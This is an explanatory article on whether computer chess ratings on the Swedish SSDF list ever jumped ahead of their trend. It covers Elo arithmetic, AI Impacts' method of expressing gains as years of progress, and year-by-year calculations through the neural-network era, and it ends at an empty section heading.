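# Measuring jumps in computer chess ratings as years of progress

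## Chess ratings, Deep Blue and the question of sudden progress

Deep Blue was a chess computer that IBM built in the 1990s. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York. It was the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a match at tournament time limits. IBM's history of the machine, *Deep Blue*, calls the win an "inflection point in computing". Much of the press treated the match as a test of whether human intelligence was still superior.

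In a short study called *Historic trends in chess AI*, AI Impacts, a research group that tries to work out how AI will develop, tracked the rating of the top chess program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. The group found no jump that put the ratings ten or more years ahead of their earlier trend. The only smaller jump it noted, of about four years, came in 2008.

Either the excitement of 1997 was about something other than a jump in playing strength, or there was a jump that the Swedish list missed. Programs that improve steadily will still pass the world champion on some particular day, and that day will make headlines. But Deep Blue never appears on the Swedish list, so a smooth list doesn't show that Deep Blue was unremarkable.

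People who study AI have a practical reason to care whether progress is gradual or sudden. If AI systems improve gradually, each resembles the one before, so governments, companies and researchers can learn from weaker systems what to expect of stronger ones. If ability can leap by a decade's worth of progress in one step, they have less time to prepare, and what they learned from earlier systems may be a poor guide. One way to investigate this is to check how often past technologies made such leaps. AI Impacts studied chess as part of a larger investigation of this kind. Chess is a useful case because its ratings go back decades and because some people have long taken skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence.

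### The matches of 1996 and 1997

Deep Blue grew out of a student project at Carnegie Mellon University, where Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell worked on chess machines in the 1980s. One of these machines, Deep Thought, was the first computer to beat a grandmaster in regulation play. IBM hired both men in 1989. Deep Blue combined an IBM supercomputer with custom chips designed only for chess. The 1997 version examined about 200 million positions per second, roughly twice as many as the 1996 version.

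Kasparov first played Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. He lost the opening game, the first that a world champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions, then won three games and drew two to win the match 4–2. In the 1997 rematch, Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, and the next three were draws. In the sixth game, Kasparov made a well-known opening mistake on the seventh move and resigned after 19 moves, so Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

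In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) described the match's reception soon afterwards. IBM had prepared a press room for 90 people but accredited more than 300, and *Newsweek* ran a cover story titled "The Brain's Last Stand". Before the match, most experts had predicted that Kasparov would take at least four of the six points. Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that most of the computer chess community had "not (yet)" expected the machine to win. Specialists thought a machine would win eventually, but it happened earlier than they had guessed. Their surprise is evidence about their forecasts, which may or may not have followed the trend in machine performance.

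People also disagreed about what the result meant for chess. AI Impacts dates superhuman computer chess from this match. Schaeffer and Plaat, writing at the time, did not go that far. They thought Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances, and that Deep Blue had yet to show it could beat the other top grandmasters. Six games can't settle this dispute, and comparing Deep Blue with the machines of 1990 or 2005 requires a common scale, which a match score doesn't provide.

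### Elo ratings

The scale that chess uses carries the name of Arpad Elo, who designed it for the United States Chess Federation. An Elo rating means little by itself. What matters is the difference between two ratings, because the difference predicts the *expected score*: the share of the points that one player should take from the other over a series of games, with a draw as half a point. If a player's rating is $d$ points above the opponent's, the expected score is

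$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

For equal players $d$ is zero and the formula gives one half. For a lead of 100 points, $10^{-100/400}$ is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is 0.64, so the stronger player should collect 64% of the points. Other leads work the same way:

| Rating lead | Expected score | Expected result over 20 games | Points won per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10–10 | 1 |
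| 100 | 64% | 12.8–7.2 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 76% | 15.2–4.8 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 91% | 18.2–1.8 | 10 |
| 600 | 97% | 19.4–0.6 | 32 |

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so an expected score of 64% is not the same as a 64% chance of winning. A player can score 64% over 100 games by winning 64 and losing 36, or by winning 28 and drawing 72.

Every 400 points of lead multiplies the ratio in the last column by ten, but the expected score rises more slowly as the lead grows. The first 100 points add 14 percentage points to the expected score, while the 200 points between a lead of 400 and a lead of 600 add only six. Over 20 games, that six-point difference changes the match score by 1.2 points, about what one lucky win could add. Lopsided matches are therefore a bad way to measure a rating gap.

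The number 400 is a convention. The University at Buffalo course notes *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) explain that the American federation already treated 200 points as the width of one class of players, and it was tempting to let a lead of one class stand for a score of about 75%. With 400 as the divisor, the formula gives 76%, which is close enough. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), calls the scale "an arbitrary one" in its rating regulations. Adding 500 points to every rating would not change any prediction.

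In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan puts the informal threshold for a chess master at a rating of 2200 and the requirement for a grandmaster at 2500. He counts only eleven players who had ever reached 2800. Kasparov was the first of them, and went into the 1997 match rated 2820.

### Performance ratings

The formula also runs backwards. Given a result, one can ask what rating would have made that result the expected one, and the answer is the player's *performance rating* for the match or event. Against a single opponent, a player who scores a share $p$ of the points has performed at the opponent's rating plus

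$$d = 400 \log_{10} \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If a player scores 3½ out of 6, then $p$ is 0.583 and $d$ is 58, so the performance rating is 58 points above the opponent's rating. If one of the player's wins had been a loss, the score would be 2½ out of 6 and the performance rating would be 58 points below the opponent's. Changing the result of one game therefore moves the performance rating by 117 points, which is more than the rating gap at which the stronger player is expected to score 64%.

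Ratings from short events are always this unreliable, and Regan notes that the US federation labels any rating from 25 or fewer games "provisional". Perfect scores are a worse problem because the formula divides by zero when $p$ is 1. No finite rating makes a clean sweep the expected result, so FIDE uses a notional difference of 800 points.

### The Swedish list

A performance rating becomes trustworthy when it rests on hundreds of games against many opponents. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF, from its Swedish initials), a group of enthusiasts, supplied such ratings for chess programs. Göran Grottling managed its rating list from 1984 and Thoralf Karlsson from 1990. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF*, Lars Sandin succeeded Karlsson as chairman in 2013.

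SSDF explained its testing in an FAQ that Grottling posted in July 1995. Members played the games at home, on their own computers or on machines lent by vendors, and the association accepted no results from outsiders or from anyone with a commercial interest in computer chess. Many of the early entrants were stand-alone chess computers, which needed a person to operate them. One tester owned six computers and usually ran three games at once. Automatic play between PCs began only in November 1994, eleven years after the association started testing. By the end of that year, 132 testers had produced more than 40,000 games, and one of them had produced 5,770.

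Every game ran at tournament speed, 40 moves in two hours, or an average of three minutes a move. The standard match was 20 games. A match between two PC programs needed two PCs, because a program that shared a machine with its opponent couldn't think during the opponent's turn. Testers tried to give each new program a mixture of opponents, including old programs that members had stored away, because a programmer might have prepared opening moves specifically against the current market leaders. They also regarded matches between opponents more than 400 points apart as meaningless, for the reason shown in the table above.

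To calculate a rating, the association's software applied Elo's formulas to the average rating of a program's opponents and the points the program had scored against them. An SSDF rating is therefore, in effect, a performance rating over all the games a program has played. On the last list, for example, the leading program, Lc0, had scored 63% in 600 games against opponents with an average rating of 3493. Elo's formula, run backwards, converts 63% into a lead of 92 points, which gives a rating of 3585, one point below the published 3586.

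Games between programs determine only the differences between their ratings. To tie the list to human ratings, SSDF played several hundred games against people in serious tournaments and used the results to set the list's general level on the Swedish national scale, which ran about 150 points below the American one. This link weakened as the programs improved and the association found it harder to arrange meaningful games against humans. In 2000, it lowered the whole list by 100 points. A rating of 2500 on the Swedish list is therefore related to a grandmaster's rating of 2500, but not necessarily equivalent.

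Each entry on the list is a program running on a particular machine. SSDF estimated in 1995 that doubling a computer's clock speed added about 70 rating points. The hardware log in *The SSDF rating list, 2019-07* (Sandin and Haworth, 2019) lists six levels of test PC, from a 90 MHz Pentium to an eight-core processor at 3.6 GHz. Arasan 23.4 appears twice on the last list, at 3444 on the older of the two machines then in use and at 3523 on the newer. The rise of the top rating over the decades therefore reflects both better programs and faster computers.

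The Novag Super Constellation, the leader at the end of 1984, has a rating of 1631, which is 1,955 points below Lc0. Taken literally, the Elo formula predicts that the older machine would score about one point in 77,000 games. Nobody has played that match. The gap is the sum of many smaller ones, each estimated from games between opponents close enough in strength for the results to be informative.

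The association printed a 95% margin of error beside every rating. For Lc0 on the last list, the margin was about 30 points either way. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* had introduced the same version of Lc0 at 3610 after 297 games, making it the first program rated above 3600. Seven months and about 300 more games later, its rating was below 3600. SSDF had warned readers in 1995 not to attach any significance to differences of 10 or 20 points.

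The series ends with Sandin's *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*, which gives a total of 164,540 games by 440 computers. The commentary still mentions looking forward to more games among the leaders.

Deep Blue could hardly have appeared on a list like this. SSDF tested what its members could buy or borrow, but IBM never sold Deep Blue, and retired it to a museum after the match. In 1995 even the TASC R30, a strong and exclusive chess computer that a few members owned, had no entry of its own because neither the maker nor any retailer would lend the association one. At the end of 1997 the top program on the Swedish list was HIARCS 6.0, running on a 200 MHz Pentium PC.

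## How a jump is converted into years of progress

A rating list records how much the leading program gained from one year to the next. Whether a gain was unusually large depends on how fast programs had been improving before it. AI Impacts therefore expresses a gain as the number of years it would have taken on the earlier trend. Counting in years also lets the group compare chess ratings with bridge lengths and other quantities measured in different units.

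### The calculation

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as it stood in December 2019. A researcher chooses a metric, such as the length of the world's longest bridge span, and lists the dates and values of its records. For each new record, the researcher then picks the stretch of past data that best represents the trend up to that time. This stretch is the *baseline period*. The *previous rate*, $r$, is the average yearly progress between its first and last points:

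$$r = \frac{x_{\text{last}} - x_{\text{first}}}{t_{\text{last}} - t_{\text{first}}}$$

Dividing the new gain by this rate gives the years of progress that the gain represents. Subtracting the years that have passed since the last record leaves the *discontinuity*, $D$:

$$D = \frac{x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{last}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}})$$

In AI Impacts' example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. This means the metric reached 800 units 95 years earlier than it would have at the old rate.

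The George Washington Bridge in New York is a real case. A bridge's span is the distance between two neighboring supports. The baseline period starts with the Menai Suspension Bridge of 1826, which had a span of 577 feet, and ends with the record of 1929, which was 1,850 feet. Over those 103 years the record grew by 12.4 feet a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge raised it to 3,501 feet. At the previous rate, the extra 1,651 feet would have taken 134 years. Only two had passed, so the discontinuity is 132 years, the figure that AI Impacts gives. Its figures for other bridges come out in the same way:

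| Bridge | Year | Gain over last record (feet) | Previous rate (feet per year) | Years of progress | Years elapsed | Discontinuity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Suspension Bridge | 1834 | 312 | 0.76 | 411 | 8 | 403 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | 1,651 | 12.4 | 134 | 2 | 132 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 1937 | 699 | 27.8 | 25 | 6 | 19 |
| Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge | 1998 | 1,902 | 26.1 | 73 | 17 | 56 |

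The previous rate more than doubled between 1931 and 1937 because the baseline period now ended with the George Washington Bridge. At the old rate of 12.4 feet a year, the Golden Gate Bridge would have counted as 51 years of progress rather than 19. A big jump therefore makes the next one harder to detect.

AI Impacts calculates the average rate of progress from only the first and last records in the baseline period, so a highly unusual record at either end can distort the rate. A line of best fit would take every record into account. The group defends the simple average by saying that the researcher has already chosen a period in which progress looks regular. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of period.

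### Stalls and fast-moving fields

Because the formula subtracts the years that have passed, catching up after a stall doesn't count as a discontinuity. Suppose the metric in AI Impacts' example had stayed at 600 units for 100 years before jumping to 800. The jump would still represent 100 years of progress, but since 100 years had passed, it would only return the metric to its old trend line, and the discontinuity would be zero. People who saw it might well have found it as startling as the jump after five years.

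The division has a less obvious effect. The faster a field has been moving, the larger the gain it needs to register as a jump. The Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge in Japan added six times as many feet to the record as the Great Suspension Bridge had, and scored about a seventh as many years. To reach a discontinuity of ten years, a new record must exceed the last one by

$$r \times (10 + \text{years elapsed})$$

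About 14 feet would have been enough in 1834, but by 1998 it took about 700 feet. When a metric has one data point a year, as with the year-end leaders on the Swedish chess list, a single year's gain must be at least eleven times the average yearly gain up to then.

In slow-moving fields, by contrast, a small improvement can count as many years of progress. In 1884 the Washington Monument became the world's tallest structure, standing about 30 feet higher than Lincoln Cathedral, which had set the record in 1311. Record heights had grown so slowly over the preceding millennia that 30 feet amounted to nearly seven centuries of progress. After subtracting the 573 years between the two records, AI Impacts still counts this as a jump of more than 100 years.

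A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an essay that looks for sudden progress in 50 technologies, applied the same arithmetic to AI. A secret national project costing about $1 trillion would have cost 10,000 times as much as the largest AI projects of the time, which cost about $100 million. But the computing power used in the largest projects had been growing so quickly that the commenter estimated the jump at slightly under four years of progress, which is too small for AI Impacts to report.

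Whether this is a fault depends on what one wants to know. Dividing by the previous rate is right for judging whether someone who extrapolated the trend would have been badly wrong. It can mislead about whether society had time to react, because four years of progress in a very fast field may be more disruptive than 100 years in a slow one. Another commenter on the essay goes further, arguing that a development can look continuous in hindsight because a few specialists had watched some number climb for years, even though it surprised everyone else. The commenter would rather ask whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and the decisions they had to make, which $D$ doesn't measure.

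### Choosing the past trend

The formula assumes that progress follows a straight line. Many technologies grow by a roughly constant percentage instead, and for those the same steps apply to the logarithm of the metric. If a metric grew from $x_{\text{first}}$ to $x_{\text{last}}$ over a baseline period of $T$ years, then

$$D = T \times \frac{\ln(x_{\text{new}}/x_{\text{last}})}{\ln(x_{\text{last}}/x_{\text{first}})} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}})$$

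The choice between the two versions can change the result considerably. Suppose the metric in AI Impacts' example had risen from 300 to 600 units over 150 years, an average of two units a year. On a linear trend, the leap to 800 is a discontinuity of 95 years. On an exponential trend, the metric doubles every 150 years, so an increase by a third takes 62 years and the discontinuity is 57 years.

AI Impacts expects trends to be linear or exponential unless they are very clearly something else, and its researchers did not usually look for better-fitting curves. They tended to treat a curve that doesn't bend upward as linear and to choose exponential in ambiguous cases. Choosing exponential is cautious because, for a rising metric, an exponential curve between two endpoints is steepest at the end and steeper still beyond it, so it always gives a smaller discontinuity than a straight line. For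 the Swedish chess ratings, AI Impacts assumed a linear trend.

The researchers reconsidered the trend at every data point but seldom changed it. In their example, a metric was flat from 1900 until 1967 and then rose steeply. To judge a new value in 1992, a researcher might use only the linear progress since 1967. This is reasonable if the change in 1967 was real and lasting, which is a matter of judgment.

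A researcher generally keeps the old trend after a single jump, but after two in a row starts a new trend at the third point. Suppose that a metric rises from 50 to 100 units over 50 years and then gains 20 units in each of the next three years. The first gain counts as a jump of 19 years, and the second as a jump of about 14, because the first has already raised the average. The third is measured against the new trend of 20 units a year, so its discontinuity is zero. If the researcher had kept the old baseline period, the third gain would have counted as another jump, of almost 11 years.

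A point also needs at least two earlier ones to provide a rate for comparison. The researchers excluded points if they suspected that earlier records were missing, or if the value itself was too uncertain. They also set aside the first step up from zero, because every metric that starts at zero has one. AI Impacts' earlier page *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of the first scooter of a new brand, which takes the number of such scooters from zero to one. There was no progress before that step, so it counts as infinitely many years of progress.

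### Choosing the metric and the data

Most technologies have many possible metrics. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton, AI Impacts suggests the amount a worker can gin in a day, the cost of ginning a dollar's worth of cotton and the number of injuries, among others. It avoided metrics that nobody cares about and metrics that someone could construct specifically to contain a jump. Otherwise, it chose metrics largely based on what data it could find.

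For each date, the investigators recorded the best performance they were confident had been reached. If they knew only that an improvement had arrived between 2010 and 2015, they entered it at 2015, which can merge several small steps into one. Year-end chess ratings raise the same difficulty, because all the progress between one December and the next counts as a single step. In the AXRP interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), Grace, one of the investigation's main authors, described the measure as years of progress "in one go" and admitted that this was vague. A series of small steps within ten minutes would be sudden enough for most purposes.

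### Size and robustness

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity *moderate* if it equals between 10 and 100 years of progress, and *large* if it equals at least 100. It calls both *substantial* and doesn't normally report smaller ones.

A jump can come out as many years of progress because the trend it is measured against is unreliable. If the earlier records are few or scattered, many different lines would fit them about equally well, and the next record could easily miss the one the researcher drew. A researcher therefore also judged, without a formula, whether each jump was a clear departure from a well-established trend, and the group calls the jumps that passed *robust*. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that she made these judgments herself and that a jump had to be larger to pass when the past trend was more ambiguous.

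A discontinuity of more years is not necessarily more robust. AI Impacts lists eight bridges with discontinuities of more than ten years, and five of them held up better than the rest when the researchers tried other straight lines. The Great Suspension Bridge, at 403 years, was one of the five, but only the George Washington Bridge, at 132 years, seemed to Grace clearly out of line with the past. Cotton gins are an even more extreme case. Two machines from 1747 and 1788 appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their trend, but AI Impacts thinks this could easily be because it doesn't know about earlier machines.

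A jump can also make the later trend unclear. The Pyramid of Djoser was far taller than any earlier structure known to the researchers, so it counts as a large robust discontinuity. The pyramid at Meidum, about 40 years later, was taller still, but it counts as large and not robust because Grace couldn't say how the trend should have continued after Djoser.

None of these categories covers a small jump in an exceptionally regular trend. Grace noticed the four-year jump of 2008 because she found the chess ratings so smooth, but it is too small to count as even moderate. It might have ranked higher if measured against the normal scatter of the data instead of a fixed ten years.

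### Results for 38 trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded over the following years, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of these trends had at least one jump of ten years or more.

| | All jumps of ten years or more | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
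| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

One event can produce jumps in several trends. The Pyramid of Djoser, for instance, appears in three series of record heights. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, ten of which produced jumps that were both large and robust. These ten were the Pyramid of Djoser, the George Washington Bridge, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile, a German long-range gun of the First World War and a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

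These percentages don't measure how often technologies in general make sudden jumps, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. It collected around 90 suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora and by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. It also offered rewards of $50 to $500 for examples, according to Discover magazine. About 50 of the suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished. The group regards its figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. The figures also have some downward bias, because the group examined certain trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

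Even in this sample, 18 of the 38 trends had no jump of ten years or more, as with the chess ratings. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, contained 73 of the 88 jumps. The six that tracked roughly how well a product did its job had only two jumps, neither of them large. A chess rating looks more like a measure of performance than of a feature. If so, a smooth record was to be expected, and the overall figure of 53% is a poor benchmark.

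Jumps were more common in trends that were hard to describe with a single curve. In ten of the trends, the researchers switched between a linear and an exponential description as the data came in, and all ten had jumps. The 20 trends that kept one shape throughout were about half as likely to have any. The method may explain some of this difference, because a badly fitting curve produces apparent jumps, but real changes in the rate of progress probably contribute too. Fifteen trends had a relatively sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a sign that faster progress may follow.

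On average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large robust jumps. At that rate, a trend with 30 testable points, about as many as the yearly chess ratings provide, would have roughly a two-in-three chance of containing none. The comparison is rough because many of the other series have gaps of decades or centuries between points. Still, it suggests that 34 years of chess ratings without a century-sized jump are weak evidence that progress in computer chess is unusually smooth.

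*A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid the selection problem by taking its 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Its author judged that 19 had seen a discontinuity, 12 of them a big one, and that another 13 might have. Guessing that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the author estimated that about 8% of technologies undergo a large robust jump, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends. The judgments came mostly from reading Wikipedia articles and may be generous. Someone who had worked on the AI Impacts investigation replied that, of the eight technologies both projects covered, the essay listed seven as plausible big discontinuities, while AI Impacts had found jumps in three.

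### Dates and revisions

AI Impacts first published its results page in February 2015. Several people contributed over the next few years, using somewhat different methods, and in 2019 the group tried to make the case studies consistent. It published its chess study in February 2020 and last updated it that May. Grace announced the overall results in April 2020. The wiki copy of the results (AI Impacts, 2015), last updated in March 2021, has the same totals, and the wiki copy of the method (AI Impacts, 2019) still describes the December 2019 procedure. In a July 2021 AXRP interview, Grace again counted ten very large, robust discontinuities in 38 trends.

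She had corrected enough mistakes to assume that others remained. She thought further checking might well change one or two entries on the list of ten events, but she would have been surprised if it added or removed more than three. The chess figure had also changed. The earlier page on sudden progress in AI, which used a graph of the Swedish ratings to illustrate the measure, dated the jump to 2007 and put it at a bit over five years.

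## What the Swedish rating list shows, year by year

AI Impacts took its chess ratings from a Wikipedia table of the top program on the Swedish list at the end of each year, and noted that it had not verified them. It found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and one of about four years in 2008, using a calculation short enough to repeat.

The simplest baseline period starts with the first rating in the series, in 1984, so the previous rate at any point is the average yearly gain since then. Other starting years give different results, but this one reproduces the group's figure for 2008.

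| Year | Year-end leader | Rating | Gain over the year before | Previous rate (points per year) | Discontinuity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | – | – | – |
| 1996 | Rebel 8.0 | 2337 | 31 | 61.4 | −0.5 |
| 1997 | HIARCS 6.0 | 2418 | 81 | 58.8 | 0.4 |
| 1998 | Fritz 5.0 | 2460 | 42 | 60.5 | −0.3 |
| 1999 | Chess Tiger 12.0 | 2594 | 134 | 59.2 | 1.3 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 2935 | 33 | 57.8 | −0.4 |
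| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3238 | 303 | 56.7 | 4.3 |
| 2018 | Stockfish 9 | 3502 | 96 | 53.8 | 0.8 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3573 | 44 | 54.2 | −0.2 |
| 2023 | Lc0 0.29.0 | 3586 | 5 | 51.3 | −0.9 |

A negative figure means that the year's gain fell short of the trend.

### The sums for 1997, 1999 and 2008

Between the end of 1984 and the end of 1996, the top rating rose from 1631 to 2337. That is 706 points in 12 years, or 58.8 a year. At the end of 1997 the leader stood 81 points higher, so

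$$D_{1997} = \frac{2418 - 2337}{58.8} - 1 = 1.4 - 1 = 0.4$$

The list gained 1.4 years of progress that year, which put it 0.4 years ahead of its trend. The figure is for HIARCS 6.0 running on an ordinary Pentium PC. The series does not include Deep Blue.

Even the 0.4 for 1997 is doubtful, and the true figure could easily be zero. *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) gives a margin of error of 24 points for HIARCS 6.0 and 18 for Rebel 8.0, the leader of 1996. If the two errors are independent, the gap between the programs is uncertain by about 30 points, or half a year of progress.

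The gain in 1999 was larger. Chess Tiger 12.0 finished the year 134 points above the leader of 1998, which is 2.3 years of progress at 59.2 points a year. Subtracting the year that had passed leaves a discontinuity of 1.3 years. In 2008 Deep Rybka 3 raised the top rating by 303 points, or 5.3 years of progress at 56.7 points a year, which makes the discontinuity 4.3 years. AI Impacts' older figure of a bit over five years may be the same calculation without the subtraction.

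The series has 32 testable points from 1986, the first year with two earlier ratings to compare against, to 2018. It has no rating for 1994, so the gain reported for 1995 covers two years. Only seven of the 32 points are ahead of the trend: 1990, 1997, 1999, 2001, 2006, 2008 and 2018. The lead is smallest in 1997 and is more than a year only in 1999 and 2008.

Of the 32 points, 25 fall short of the trend they help to define, for two reasons. The first is the 196-point gain in 1985, which opens the series and was exceeded only in 2008. It comes too early to be a testable point, but for years afterwards it raised the previous rate, the average against which later gains are measured. That average fell from 98 points a year at the end of 1986 to 54 at the end of 2017. The second reason is that progress was uneven, typically with several slow years followed by one good one. For example, the top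 rating rose by only 17 points between 2003 and 2005, then by 94 in 2006.

### Checking the ratings

AI Impacts didn't verify its data, but the Wikipedia table can be checked against SSDF's own figures. The list that Sandin and Haworth published in July 2020 contains most of the old leaders, and its rating for every year-end leader from 1990 to 2006 is within seven points of Wikipedia's.

This agreement also rules out a possible problem with the scale. SSDF lowered its ratings by 100 points in 2000, and Sonas (2003), in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, points to the dip this left in a graph of the top ratings. A researcher who copied each year's rating from the list published at the time would find a fall in 2000 that didn't reflect weaker play. For example, SSDF rated Genius 3.0 on a 90 MHz Pentium at 2439 in April 1995, but the 2020 list has the same program on the same machine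 at 2313. The recalibration accounts for 100 of the 126 points of difference, and later games probably account for the rest. Wikipedia's ratings for the 1990s match the lowered scale, so the dip isn't in AI Impacts' data.

The two sources differ more after 2006. The 2020 list has Rybka 2.3.1 at 2923 instead of 2935, and Deep Rybka 3 at 3194 instead of 3238. A new leader's rating tends to fall as it plays more games, because a program is more likely to reach the top of the list when its results overstate its strength. Recalculating with the 2020 ratings, but keeping 1631 for 1984, leaves the discontinuities for 1997 and 1999 at 0.4 and 1.3 years and reduces the one for 2008 from 4.3 years to 3.8.

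### Faster test machines

Sonas, a chess statistician, estimated in 2003 that better hardware was adding about 40 points a year to the top Swedish ratings and better software about 30. The hardware gains came in jumps of around 80 points roughly every two years. SSDF chose when to change its test machines, so its timing affects the results of a year-by-year test.

One of the leaps came in 1997. Rebel 8.0 had led the 1996 list on a 90 MHz Pentium, and HIARCS 6.0 led the 1997 list on a 200 MHz Pentium. SSDF ran several programs on both machines, so the list of July 2020 makes it possible to separate the two kinds of progress:

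| Program | Rating on 90 MHz Pentium | Rating on 200 MHz Pentium | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel 8 | 2341 | 2413 | 72 |
| HIARCS 6 | 2338 | 2423 | 85 |
| Genius 5 | 2334 | 2396 | 62 |
| MChess Pro 6 | 2316 | 2411 | 95 |
| Rebel 9 | 2342 | 2424 | 82 |

The faster PC added 79 points on average. SSDF's 1995 rule of thumb, about 70 points for each doubling of clock speed, predicts 81. On the older PC, HIARCS 6 was three points weaker than Rebel 8, so practically the whole gain of 1997 came from the new test machine.

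In 1999 the gain was split more evenly between hardware and software. According to ChessBase's *fritz tops the computer lists again* (2002), HIARCS 7.0 led the list in January on the 200 MHz Pentium. By December the leader, Chess Tiger 12.0, ran on a 450 MHz AMD processor. The five programs rated on both machines gained an average of 69 points from the change, about half of the year's 134-point rise.

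Faster computers were part of the progress in computer chess, so it is reasonable for the ratings to include their effect. But the dates of the bumps partly reflect when SSDF, a group of Swedish enthusiasts, got new PCs. The 2008 gain also coincided with a change of test machine. If SSDF had upgraded a little every year, the series would have looked even smoother.

### What would have counted as a jump

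A verdict of "no jump" is informative only if a jump could have happened and the list could have recorded it. By AI Impacts' rules, a ten-year discontinuity in 1997 required 11 years' worth of progress:

$$11 \times 58.8 \approx 647 \text{ points}$$

The leader would have needed a rating of about 2984 at the end of 1997. The real list passed that level in 2008.

Such a program would have been expected to score almost 98% against Rebel 8.0. If each doubling of speed was worth 70 rating points over the whole range, getting there by speed alone would have taken more than nine doublings, or a computer about 600 times as fast. That would be a large jump for a product an SSDF member could buy in a shop, though a ten-year jump doesn't seem impossible in principle.

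The threshold was also well above any yearly gain in the series. In 2008, when the previous rate was slightly lower, a ten-year jump required 624 points. Deep Rybka 3 gained 303, the largest yearly gain on record and just under half of that.

A *large* discontinuity, of 100 years or more, would have required a jump of 101 × 58.8, or about 5,940 points, in 1997. At the rate before 2008, the figure is about 5,730. Either jump is around three times the entire gain from 1984 to 2023, which was 1,955 points over 39 years of better programs and faster machines, and it would have had to happen in a single year. A gain of 5,940 points corresponds to 85 doublings in speed, a factor of more than 10²⁵.

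SSDF couldn't have measured a leap of that size anyway. Fritz 5.32, one of the programs it tested most heavily, played about 3,000 games. If a new program had played that many games against the old leader and won all but one, which it drew, Elo's formula would have put it about 1,510 points ahead. In 1997 that would have been a discontinuity of 25 years. To show a jump of 100 years, SSDF would have needed a chain of other new programs in the same year, each close enough in strength to the next for their games to measure the difference.

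The chess ratings were therefore almost certain to contain no large discontinuity, so the lack of one is very weak evidence that progress was smooth. The absence of ten-year jumps is better evidence, but a program 600 points ahead of all others would have had no opponent within the 400-point range that SSDF considered meaningful, so its first rating would have been rough.

### Neural networks and the last years of the list

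AI Impacts' data end in 2018, shortly before a change in how the strongest chess programs (engines) evaluate positions. Programmers had traditionally written the rules for this by hand, for example by assigning values to pieces and penalties to an exposed king. In newer engines, a neural network learns to evaluate positions from a very large number of examples. Lc0 runs a big network on a graphics card. Stockfish 12, the leader at the end of 2020, combined a much smaller network with the fast search of earlier versions and ran on an ordinary processor.

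The list shows no jump in 2020, though a new method that replaces decades of hand-written chess knowledge might have produced one. Sandin and Haworth's list of December 2019 has Stockfish 10 at 3529 after 680 games, the same rating as in the Wikipedia table. A year later Stockfish 12 stood at 3573. The gain of 44 points was worth 0.8 years at the previous rate of 54.2 points a year, so 2020 finished 0.2 years behind the trend.

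Comparisons between old and new versions of a single program support the same conclusion. On Sandin's last list, at the end of 2023, Stockfish 12 is only 18 points above Stockfish 11, the last version without a neural network, and both ratings have a margin of error of at least 23 points. Sandin (2022), in *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2022-12-31*, reports a bigger effect for the engine Booot. Version 7, for which Booot's author had written a neural-network evaluation, was rated 42 points above the last version with an ordinary one, which is still less than one year of progress on the old trend.

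After 2020 the top rating barely rose. By Wikipedia's figures, it gained 5 points in 2021, 3 in 2022 and 5 in 2023. At the rate up to 2020, those 13 points would have taken about a quarter of a year, so the list fell about 2.8 years behind that pace in three years. SSDF's own list for the end of 2022 has Lc0 0.28.2 in first place at 3575, while Wikipedia has an older version at 3581. For 2023 both give the same rating, but Wikipedia again names the older version. By SSDF's figures, the top rating fell slightly in 2022 and rose 11 points in 2023.

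The test hardware may explain part of the slowdown. SSDF had been using the same type of eight-core processor since 2017, although Lc0 also used a graphics card. One reader replying to Sandin's last list asked for an upgrade because a newer processor was about four times as fast. That speedup would have added 140 points under the 1995 rule, which is probably too high an estimate for engines this strong.

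The leading engines had also become hard to tell apart. In 40-game matches, Stockfish 16 drew 20–20 with both Lc0 0.29.0 and Dragon Komodo 3.3, and Lc0 beat Dragon by one point. The top ten entries on the last list are within 30 rating points of each other, which is about the margin of error on the leader's rating.

### Where the top engines stand in 2026

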